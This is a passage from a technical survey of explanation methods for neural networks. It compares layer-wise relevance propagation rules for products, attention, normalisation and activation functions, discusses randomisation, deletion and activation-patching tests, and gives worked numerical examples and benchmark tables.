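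Gu and colleagues also covered the highest-scoring spot in each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a patch of average colours, 9 by 9 pixels in size, and measured the drop in the score of the correct class:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
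| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

They took the larger drops as a sign that contrastive LRP separates classes better. But Guided Backpropagation came first on VGG-16 even though its maps barely respond to the class, so this test can't measure how well a method separates classes. The zebra and elephant maps are better evidence of class separation.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting the maps does not stop them from converging. Subtraction enlarges the small difference that remains, and the tiny difference they found between the cat and dog maps is essentially what contrastive LRP would display. The difference can still point to the right animal, as it did for the zebra, but it shrinks as the chain gets longer, and the method shows nothing once the two maps are equal.

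They also reject the cause that Gu and colleagues proposed, which is that the maps look alike because the same ReLUs are active and max-pooling selects the same inputs whichever class is explained. LRP-0 uses the same active neurons and max-pooling choices, yet it did not converge, so these can't be the whole cause.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP rules did badly in tests that randomised the network's weights, but did clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in tests that hid parts of the image. For the second kind of test, described in the paper's 2022 preprint, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies, one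 after another, and recorded how the class score fell on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks.

Their first objection is that SSIM rewards noise. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in matching patches of two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and c is a small constant. With both variances equal to 1 and c = 0.01, a covariance of 0.9 gives 0.90, while a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Two maps of random numbers would therefore look like a near-perfect response to randomisation. The noise from gradient shattering helps gradient maps pass.

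The second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the computation intact, so an accurate map should keep some of its structure. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can make the lake relevant. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, also preserve information. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the thousand classes still correlated with the original ones. LRP showed that most of the explanation passed through the skip connection and hardly changed.

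Strong activations also tend to stay important when the weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues derived the probability that, with random weights, a group of weak activations contributes more to a neuron than a group of strong ones. For two groups of equal size, with one at least ten times stronger, this probability is about 3%. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but that it should not be used to rank methods.

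The SSIM values of 0.4 to 0.8 for the methods that passed therefore don't show that those methods explain the network better. But neither objection accounts for the cat and dog maps, which were almost equal even though the network kept its trained weights and only the explained class changed. The test with random relevance didn't use SSIM or random weights either. So the evidence that alpha-1-beta-0 ignores the class doesn't depend on the randomisation test.

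### A disputed exception

The CLEVR-XAI results seemed to be a counterexample, because alpha-1-beta-0 did well there. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) reported in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that their results sometimes contradicted earlier comparisons of methods. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Arras et al. claimed in the 2022 version that deep Taylor decomposition maps did not have the problem in this setting.

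Sixt and Landgraf tried to reproduce this by computing alpha-1-beta-0 maps for the correct answer and for an incorrect one. The maps showed no visible difference.

Both findings can be true. The map can highlight the right object because the question affects which neurons are active, but the answer depends on the final layer, where the rule is weakest. For a question about a sphere's material, the map may highlight the sphere whether one explains "metal" or "rubber". Such a map shows which object the network used, but not why it chose one material over the other. The benchmark scores only whether the map highlights the right object.

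### Filtering out the negative evidence

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose a single explanation for why some maps ignore the class and why those maps still do so well when a test hides the regions they highlight. They describe alpha-1-beta-0, Guided Backpropagation and two related methods as filters that follow the gradient but discard some of its negative terms. Neither the rank-one theorem nor the criticism of SSIM explains the good test results. The theorem, which is about non-negative matrices, also doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, because that method applies a ReLU during the backward pass.

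Their main idea is that filtering makes the map resemble the input. A ReLU neuron without a bias is active only if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, which means that its weight vector is less than 90° from the input. For example, an input of (1, 0) activates four neurons with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). If the third lowers the output and the others raise it by equal amounts, the gradient adds the other three vectors and subtracts the third, which gives (2, −1). Filtering out the third gives (3, −0.5), which raises the cosine similarity with the input from 0.89 to 0.99.

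Zheng and colleagues proved that the filtered result approaches a rescaled copy of the input when one hidden layer has enough random neurons and their weights have no preferred direction. Random weights at the top of a network therefore don't prevent the map from looking like the photograph. The resemblance was weaker in a trained VGG-16, where the edges of the main object remained but background details such as leaves disappeared because they didn't activate neurons in the higher layers.

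This would explain the good results in tests that hide regions. High-scoring pixels feed many active neurons, so covering them disrupts the computation regardless of the class being explained. The argument is plausible, especially for photographs with one main object, but it is less precise than the theorem. The proof for deeper layers also assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, which was nearly true of the random network but less true of the trained one.

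Two further experiments were meant to show that this account predicts more than its rivals. In the first, Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They argue that the rank-one account wrongly predicts no change. But removing nearly all the connections can produce columns of zeros or orthogonal columns, which the theorem excludes, so the result doesn't refute it.

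The second experiment tested whether strong activations explain the stable maps. The researchers started the backward pass from either the strongest 10% of a layer's activations or the weakest 10% of those above zero. The maps differed when the pass started from a low layer, but not when it started from a high one. This counts against strong activations as the main cause. It doesn't favour filtering over the rank-one account for alpha-1-beta-0, because a nearly rank-one chain would also produce the same map from both starting points.

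Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which information in the input the network uses, and that their values don't measure each pixel's importance. If so, a user could still see from an alpha-1-beta-0 map that a classifier relied on a watermark, but couldn't treat the values as contributions to one class, which are what LRP was designed to measure.

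## Rules for products, attention and normalisation

The rules so far divide a neuron's relevance according to how much each input adds to a sum. Many networks also contain steps in which one signal multiplies or rescales another. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text word by word, use neurons called gates, whose values between 0 and 1 scale other signals. Transformers multiply signals in their attention layers and normalise activations by dividing them by a measure of their overall size. The standard rules don't cover these steps because a product can't be split into a separate contribution from each factor, just as neither the 2 nor the 3 in 2 × 3 = 6 supplies a particular part of the 6.

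LRP-0 and gradient times input are no longer equivalent in such networks, as *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) pointed out in response to papers that had treated them as the same method. One could still use gradient times input for the new steps alone, but its scores would not add up to the output. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the size of the error. If multiplying all the inputs by t multiplies the output by tᵏ, the scores sum to k times the output. For a ReLU network without biases, k is 1, so the total is correct. It is 2 for a product of two factors and 0 for a normalised activation, which stays the same when all the inputs are scaled together.

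### Two ways to divide a product

For y = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the derivatives are 3 and 2, so gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6. The scores sum to 12, twice the output of 6. Each score is correct as a leave-one-out score, since setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, but their sum counts the same 6 twice. The excess can grow with depth. If both factors of every product come from the product before it, then after five such layers the scores sum to 32 times the output.

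One solution is to split the relevance equally, which gives 3 and 3. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use this half-rule for the gates in language models to avoid what they call "spurious doubling". *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives the rule from Shapley values with a reference of zero, which divide the product equally, as they did min(x₁, x₂). The rule ignores the sizes of the factors, so 0.01 × 600 also gives 3 and 3.

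The other solution is to treat one factor as a constant and give all the relevance to the other. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) introduced this rule for LSTM gates in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, assigning zero relevance to the gate and all of it to the signal the gate scales. They argued that the gate's value still counts, because it determines how large the product is and therefore how much relevance the product receives from the layer above. A signal of 4 contributes 2 to the next layer if the gate is 0.5, and 1 if the gate is 0.25. However, the rule ignores whatever set the gate's value, so a word that influenced the output only by closing a gate would receive zero relevance.

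*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) lists this rule, called signal-take-all, with three alternatives. For a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, the product is −0.2. If its relevance is also −0.2, the four rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | −0.20 |
| Half | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Absolute: in proportion to the factors' absolute values | −0.11 | −0.09 |
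| Proportional: in proportion to the factors' signed values | −1.00 | +0.80 |

All four rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule divides the product between the gate and the signal as if it were their sum, so its scores grow without limit as that sum approaches zero, even though nothing cancels in the product.

In 2017, Arras and colleagues tried signal-take-all on an LSTM that sorted film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. When they explained the score for "very negative", the word "n't" counted against that class before "waste" and in favour of it before "worth". A negation can therefore receive sensible relevance even when the gates receive none, probably because each word also enters the network as a signal. They judged the relevance heatmaps by eye, and the network chose the right class for only 46.3% of the sentences.

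### Products of three factors

Equal splitting has a problem when a network multiplies more than two factors. You and colleagues use y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can compute it in two ways:

- **(x₁x₂)x₃.** The last multiplication gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which then splits its share into 6 and 6. The scores are (6, 6, 12).
- **x₁(x₂x₃).** The last multiplication gives 12 to x₁ and 12 to x₂x₃. The scores are (12, 6, 6).

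The function and its gradient are the same in both cases, but the most important input changes from x₃ to x₁. Each multiplication halves the relevance, so a factor that enters earlier in the computation gets less. Leave-one-out scores are 24 for every input in either order. Splitting the relevance among all three factors at once would give each 8, but only if the software treats the whole product as one operation. Signal-take-all gives x₃ all 24 in both orders if x₃ is the signal, but someone has to decide which factor is the signal.

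The earlier objection about equivalent networks concerned biases and ReLUs, and this example extends it to multiplication. You et al. also tested it in a trained network. An attention layer multiplies three matrices, Q, K and V, with a non-linear step between the two multiplications. Linear attention omits that step, so (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. The researchers built one network for each order, gave both the same weights, and trained them to classify handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, reaching 85% accuracy. The two networks' attribution scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with equal splitting, compared with 1 for integrated gradients and leave-one-out.

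The experiment shows that the scores from an equal split depend partly on the order of the multiplications. It doesn't show that any language model has an equivalent with different scores, because the non-linear step in standard attention prevents this kind of regrouping. You et al. suggest treating larger blocks of an attention layer as one operation, much as canonization merges batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer, but leave this to future work.

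### Normalisation

Normalisation has the opposite problem, because gradient times input loses the output instead of doubling it. Suppose a layer divides each activation by the length of the whole vector:

y₁ = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²)

At (3, 4) the length is 5 and y₁ = 3/5 = 0.6. The derivatives of y₁ are 0.128 and −0.096, so gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 0.384 and x₂ a score of −0.384. The scores sum to zero because scaling both inputs by the same positive factor, such as doubling them, leaves y₁ at 0.6.

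Transformers use two versions of this step. RMSNorm divides the activations by their root mean square, and LayerNorm first subtracts their mean and then divides by their standard deviation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved how much relevance survives LayerNorm under gradient times input. Ignoring the learned scale and shift that follow, the remaining fraction is

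1 − Var / (ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, which Achtibat and colleagues describe as common values, only about a millionth of the total remains. The individual scores can still be large, as in the example, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

Ali and colleagues therefore use the LN-rule, which treats the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but this step is linear, so LRP-0 can handle it. In the example, y₁ becomes x₁/5, so x₁ gets a relevance of 0.6 and x₂ gets 0. These again add up to y₁, but the rule ignores every activation's effect on the denominator. Setting x₂ to zero would raise y₁ from 0.6 to 1, so x₂ lowers y₁ by 0.4. Gradient times input gave x₂ −0.384, close to this effect, while the LN-rule gives it 0.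 The LN-rule is better for x₁, because setting x₁ to zero would lower y₁ by 0.6, which matches the relevance it assigns.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from a Taylor expansion around zero, where y₁ depends only on x₁. But with ε = 10⁻⁶ under the square root, the slope at zero is 1,000, so the expansion estimates y₁ as 3,000 instead of 0.6. The rule produces the right total only because it rescales the terms afterwards, so the derivation is weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

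An earlier rule did include the effect on the denominator. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, studied image networks that scale each neuron down when its neighbours are active:

yₖ = xₖ / (1 + b Σᵢxᵢ²)ᶜ

Here b and c are constants, and the sum includes neuron k itself. The Taylor expansion compares the actual activations with the case where only neuron k is active. Each neighbour gets a term proportional to the square of its activation, with the opposite sign to yₖ. With b = 1, c = ½ and activations of 3 and 4, the first neuron's output is 0.588. The rule assigns 0.949 to the neuron itself and −0.362 to its neighbour. Switching off the neighbour would raise the output by 0.360, so the neighbour's score is nearly exact at this input.

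They compared the expansion with holding the denominator constant, which passes all the relevance to neuron k. Their test replaced the highest-scoring pixels with random colours and measured the area under the curve of the falling class score, so lower is better. On small images from CIFAR-10, the expansion lowered the result from 37.10 to 35.47 with the epsilon rule and from 56.13 to 53.82 with alpha = 2 and beta = 1. On two collections of larger photographs, it clearly helped the epsilon rule when ε was 0.01 or 1, made the result worse when ε was 100, and made little difference to the alpha-beta rules. This is some evidence that the effect on the denominator matters, although it comes from a type of image network that transformers have since displaced.

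### Attention with fixed weights

An attention head lets a token take in information from other tokens. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. The query of one token is multiplied with the keys of the others to produce matching scores, called logits. The softmax function turns these logits zᵢ into positive weights that add up to 1:

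sᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by sᵢ. A token can therefore affect the output through its value, which supplies content, or through its query or key, which help determine how much content comes from each token.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose values are the single numbers 4 and 2. Their logits are 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5.

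| Method | First value | Second value | Query and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 4.32 |
| Fixed weights | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.96 |

Gradient times input overestimates the total by 0.82. Ali and colleagues proved that, for centred inputs, the excess is twice the covariance between the logits and the tokens' content, scaled by the derivative of the model's output. This formula also gives 0.82 here. The excess is positive when a head attends more to tokens that raise the output, so gradient times input overstates the contribution of such heads.

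The AH-rule treats the attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 as constants. The head is then a linear layer, and LRP-0 divides its output into 3 and 0.5. The rule is another version of signal-take-all, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal. Automatic differentiation software can compute the AH-rule and the LN-rule by excluding the attention weights and the normalisation denominators, respectively, from differentiation. This usually makes the backward pass faster than for plain gradient times input.

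The AH-rule does not account for why the head attended to one token more than another. If a different query reversed the weights, the output would fall from 3.5 to 2.5, but the query gets zero relevance in both cases. A token that affects a head only by directing its attention to other tokens gets no relevance from that head, although it may get some through other heads or layers.

### AttnLRP and the softmax rule

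Achtibat and colleagues wanted to include this missing effect. Their method, AttnLRP, first divides the head's output among the products sᵢvᵢ in proportion to their size, and then splits each product's relevance equally between the weight and the value. In the example, the values get 1.5 and 0.25, and so do the weights. The method must then pass the weights' relevance back through the softmax to the logits, for which it uses the rule

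R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σₖ R(sₖ))

The first logit gets 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.75) = 0.21. The second gets 0 because its value is 0. The method then splits the logits' relevance equally between the query and the keys.

Arras and colleagues proved in 2025 that the softmax rule equals gradient times input for that step and doesn't conserve relevance. In the example, the weights receive a relevance of 1.75 and pass on only 0.21. Achtibat and colleagues consider this loss correct because a softmax over N tokens returns 1/N for each even when every logit is zero. They compare this output to a bias, which may absorb relevance. They also report that earlier rules forcing the softmax to conserve relevance could become numerically unstable.

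The loss is harder to justify when the weights have no effect. If both values were 4, the output would be 4 whatever the weights were. AttnLRP correctly gives the logits zero in that case, but it has already sent half the relevance to the weights, so the tokens' scores add up to only 2. Treating the weights as fixed gives the tokens scores of 3 and 1, which add up to the output.

The rule's scores also change when the same constant is added to every logit. Adding 1 to both logits leaves the weights at 0.75 and 0.25 but changes the logits' scores from 0.21 and 0 to 0.39 and −0.19. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's logits by the same amount, so two networks with identical outputs can have different AttnLRP scores even when they multiply in the same order.

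You et al. attribute two errors to the softmax rule. The first, which they call structural bias, occurs when all the logits are equal. The softmax then returns equal weights by default, not because of anything in the input. They argue that LRP still spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, whereas leave-one-out scores would be close to zero for features close to zero. The rule's formula doesn't quite spread relevance evenly, since it always gives logits of zero a relevance of zero. Instead, the default weights cause the virtual bias to absorb a large amount of relevance.

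The second is linearisation error. The rule uses the slope at the actual logits, which may not predict what happens when a logit changes a lot. With logits of 10 and 0 and values of 4 and 2, nearly all the attention goes to the first token and the output is almost 4. Lowering the first logit to zero would reduce the output by 1, but that logit's score is only 0.0005 because the softmax is nearly flat there, which is the saturation problem again. You et al. are more concerned about large, similar logits, where they expect the slope to reveal too little. For two logits of 10, the scores are 2.5 and −2.5, while setting either logit to zero changes the output by about 1. The slope is misleading in this small case too, but it exaggerates the effect.

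### Which rule finds the right word

Neither approach has a decisive theoretical advantage, since fixed weights leave out a real effect and AttnLRP estimates it poorly in some cases. Arras and colleagues compared them in 2025 on Wikipedia sentences in which the model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. One to four nouns of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They explained the difference between the scores of the two verb forms and checked whether the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance. The benchmark has about 28,500 sentences per model, and they counted only those for which the model chose the right form.

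| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with fixed weights | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Both LRP methods did far better than gradient times input, which was no better than chance on GPT-2. AttnLRP did better than fixed weights on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, and the pattern was the same for larger versions of the three models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. Llama's feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers, have gates that multiply values together, and the two methods divide relevance differently in these products. But BERT has no such gates, so they can't be the whole reason.

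Achtibat and colleagues found a larger gap between AttnLRP and fixed weights on questions whose answers appear in a given text. On Mixtral 8x7B, the highest-scoring token was part of the answer in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with fixed weights. On Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. They attribute the gap on Mixtral to its extra non-linear parts, which include gates and a softmax used to choose which sub-networks process each token. If so, much of AttnLRP's advantage may come from how it handles these parts rather than from its attention rule.

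Like the image tests, both benchmarks measure only where the relevance falls, so a rule that lost half of it at every head could still score perfectly.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combine the two approaches. They treat the weights in attention layers as fixed but split relevance equally at the gates in feed-forward layers. The choice of rule depends on whether one factor in the product is thought of as merely directing the other.

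### GELU and SiLU

The activation functions in a transformer's feed-forward layers also need a rule. According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations of LRP for transformers, including Ali and colleagues', used special rules only in the attention blocks and the ordinary gradient for activation functions. AttnLRP and most later work use the identity rule, which passes relevance through unchanged, as LRP does with ReLUs. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the function has only one input, so relevance does not have to be divided among inputs.

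This is true of the function alone, but LRP must still divide the relevance among the neuron's inputs. Suppose a GELU neuron receives contributions of 3 and −4, so its pre-activation is −1 and its activation is −0.159. If its relevance equals its activation, the identity rule followed by LRP-0 gives the inputs 0.48 and −0.63. Removing the first input would raise the activation to almost zero, so that input lowers the activation, yet its score is positive. Removing the second would raise the activation to 3.00, an effect about five times as large as its score. LRP-0 gives no relevance to an input that keeps a ReLU neuron switched off. With GELU, such an input can receive some relevance, but far too little, because the rule still doesn't account for how the function behaves at other pre-activations.

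### Rules for individual operations

When rules are defined for each kind of layer, new architectures keep requiring new rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) instead proposes rules for elementary operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking an exponential. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients, and the proposed method, DynamicLRP, follows this graph backwards. It has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models, including image networks, language models, the speech model Whisper and Mamba, a sequence model without attention.

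The main technical difficulty is that the graph stores only what the gradient needs. The derivative of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't keep a or b, but LRP needs both values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a stored activation. It recalculates the missing values from there and completes the postponed division. The procedure still takes one backward pass.

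For additions, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values. In the first section, this division gave a positive score to a feature that lowered the output. Transformers add each layer's output to its input, so under this rule a layer that counteracts its input gets relevance with the same sign as the input's.

The rule's scores also depend on the order of additions. For 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, adding the first two terms first gives scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 1, while adding the last two first gives 1.5, 0.33 and 0.17. LRP-0 gives 3, −2 and 1 in either order. This problem especially affects methods that work on individual operations, because two programmers can write the same layer as different sequences of operations.

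DynamicLRP performed well on questions about a text, where the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in 95.1% of cases for Flan-T5-large and 93.7% for RoBERTa-large. It also matched AttnLRP on an image transformer, but in that test Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax and passed relevance only through the final multiplication in each attention layer. The result is therefore not evidence for the softmax rule. The coverage figure shows only that the software has a rule for nearly every step, and each rule still needs its own justification.

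## Tests that remove or replace inputs and internal activations

Researchers can also test an attribution by removing or replacing part of the network's computation and measuring how much the output changes. These tests need no annotations or known formula, so they work on any trained model. The results depend on how much researchers remove at a time and what they replace it with.

A small function shows why this matters:

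y = max(a, b) + c

Let a = b = 3 and c = 1, so y = 4. The leave-one-out scores are 0 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, because removing only a or only b leaves the output at 4. A deletion test removes the features one after another, starting with the highest score, and a good ranking should make the output fall quickly. Removing c first, as the leave-one-out scores dictate, gives outputs of 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2. Removing a and b first gives 4, 1 and 0, an average of 1.67. A ranking that contradicts the leave-one-out scores therefore does better on the deletion test, although both measurements are exact.

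### Random groups of features

In 2017, Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with leave-one-out on a picture of a handwritten zero. Only integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit. Deleting pixels in the order of their leave-one-out scores changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order from integrated gradients had more effect. Ancona and colleagues suggested that the middle pixels have little effect individually but a considerable effect together.

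To test this more widely, they measured how close each method comes to Sensitivity-n, the property that a group's scores add up to the effect of removing the group. For each input and each group size n, they drew 100 random groups of n features, set them to zero, and correlated the changes in output with the sums of the scores. Group sizes ranged from one feature to about 80% of all features, and they averaged the results over a thousand inputs per dataset. The models were two kinds of network for handwritten digits with four activation functions, a small network for CIFAR-10 images, the ImageNet classifier Inception V3, and a feed-forward network and an LSTM for IMDB film reviews.

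The epsilon rule matched gradient times input on the ReLU networks and failed with sigmoid and softplus. Leave-one-out scores were best for very small groups, but their correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. For large groups, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. On the feed-forward network for film reviews, all methods agreed and had nearly perfect correlations, so each word must have contributed almost independently of the others. On Inception V3, gradient-based methods often got the signs wrong.

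The experiments left out deep Taylor decomposition because it returns only positive scores. The results support that choice, since removing some features raised the output and methods with signed scores could predict this. The test reveals little about larger parts of an image, because it removes random pixels that are scattered across the image and seldom cover a whole object.

### Two LRP rules on BERT

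For transformers, the main dispute is whether to treat attention weights as fixed or to pass relevance through them, as AttnLRP does. Achtibat et al. reported that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives, including methods that perturb the input, on several language and image models. You et al. compared the two rules on BERT models trained to judge film reviews, using single sentences from the SST dataset and longer reviews from IMDB.

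The leave-one-out test hid one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's score. The deletion test removed tokens starting with the most relevant, and separately starting with the least relevant. The output should fall quickly in the first case and stay high in the second, so a larger gap between the two curves is better.

| Scores | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion gap |
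|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with fixed weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, fixed weights matched the leave-one-out scores much better, but AttnLRP had a slightly larger deletion gap. On IMDB, the correlations were almost equal, and fixed weights did better on deletion. The leave-one-out scores did worse on deletion than either LRP rule, and on IMDB their gap was about half as large. The function max(a, b) + c shows how this can happen when words are redundant. The IMDB tests also differed in that the deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out test removed single tokens.

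You et al. divided each map by its sum before calculating the correlation. This doesn't change the correlation if the sum is positive, but it reverses the correlation's sign if the sum is negative, which may have pulled some of the averages towards zero.

They also applied fixed weights in some of BERT's 12 layers and AttnLRP in the rest. On SST, fixing the weights in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than fixing them in every layer. Fixing the first six raised it only to 0.29, and fixing the tenth alone, the best single layer, raised it to 0.32. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is most harmful in the middle and later layers.

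The IMDB results only partly support this. Fixing the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30. Fixing only the last two lowered it to 0.20 but improved the deletion gap from 6.36 to 6.67.

The deletion gap on SST is also unstable in the layer-by-layer results. It was 0.98 with fixed weights in layers 2 to 12 and fell to 0.79 when the first layer was included, so AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 is too small to rank the two rules.

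### Comparison with a test that removes nothing

The 2025 verb-agreement benchmark from Arras and colleagues takes the grammatical subject as the correct answer, so it avoids removal altogether. The previous section reported how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. A second measure is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
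|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with fixed weights | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| AttnLRP | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

ALTI-Logit traces the contributions of attention layers back to the tokens but does not divide those of the feed-forward layers among them. On GPT-2, it placed the subject among the top two tokens more often than any other method, in 87% of cases for the small model and 89% for the XL model. By that measure, the size of the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP on BERT base (78%) but was close to chance on Llama.

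For BERT, AttnLRP does better on this benchmark, while fixed weights do better in the leave-one-out test on SST. The models differed in training and task, so the results don't contradict each other, but an advantage on one test doesn't always carry over to another.

Arras and colleagues also checked the signs of the scores, counting a score as correct if it was positive for the subject, or zero or negative for any other token. Random scores were correct half the time. The two LRP rules were correct only 23% to 45% of the time, and no method exceeded 61%. They attribute these results to the measure, since words other than the subject can legitimately support the right verb form. The same objection applies more weakly to the other measures, because a parser identified the subject and nobody knows how much each model relied on that word.

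### Replacing internal activations

Removal tests on inputs can't show which parts of the network carried out a task. For that, researchers use activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt but overwrites the activation of one component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of component S on input x as

s = M(x) − M(x with S replaced)

where M is a measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores of two possible answers. The replacement usually comes from a second prompt that differs in a controlled way. Some researchers use zero or the component's average activation.

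In a standard task, the model completes a sentence like "Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is Anna. In a second prompt, the two people swap roles, so the answer is Tom. If copying one component's activation from the model's run on the second prompt into its run on the first shifts the prediction towards Tom, that component carries information about who did what.

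Each component needs its own run, which is too slow for a large model with many thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the ordinary gradient at the original prompt:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the second. This takes two forward runs and one backward pass in total. (The estimate has the opposite sign to s, because it measures the output after the replacement minus the output before.)

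Relevance patching, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ρ

LRP multiplies an activation a by the coefficient ρ to get its relevance, so R = a · ρ. For a component with many activations, the products are summed. Unlike ordinary LRP, the method lets the user choose the reference for the patched component, because a′ comes from the second prompt. But ρ depends only on the original prompt, so the estimated effect is still proportional to the change in activation.

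Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the estimates from attribution patching and relevance patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the task with two names. The table lists each estimate's correlations with activation patching, with attribution patching first. The residual stream is the running sum of the layers' outputs.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
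| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
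| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

Relevance patching correlated better with the measured effects than ordinary gradients did in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The difference was most striking in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 large, where ordinary gradients had almost no correlation with the measured effects and LRP's coefficients had a correlation of 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were mostly small, and the ordinary gradient was slightly better on GPT-2 small. Relevance patching had its lowest correlations, between 0.55 and 0.62, on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Results from one large model can't show whether size was the cause, but they are a reason for caution about even larger models.

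### Which changes to the gradient help

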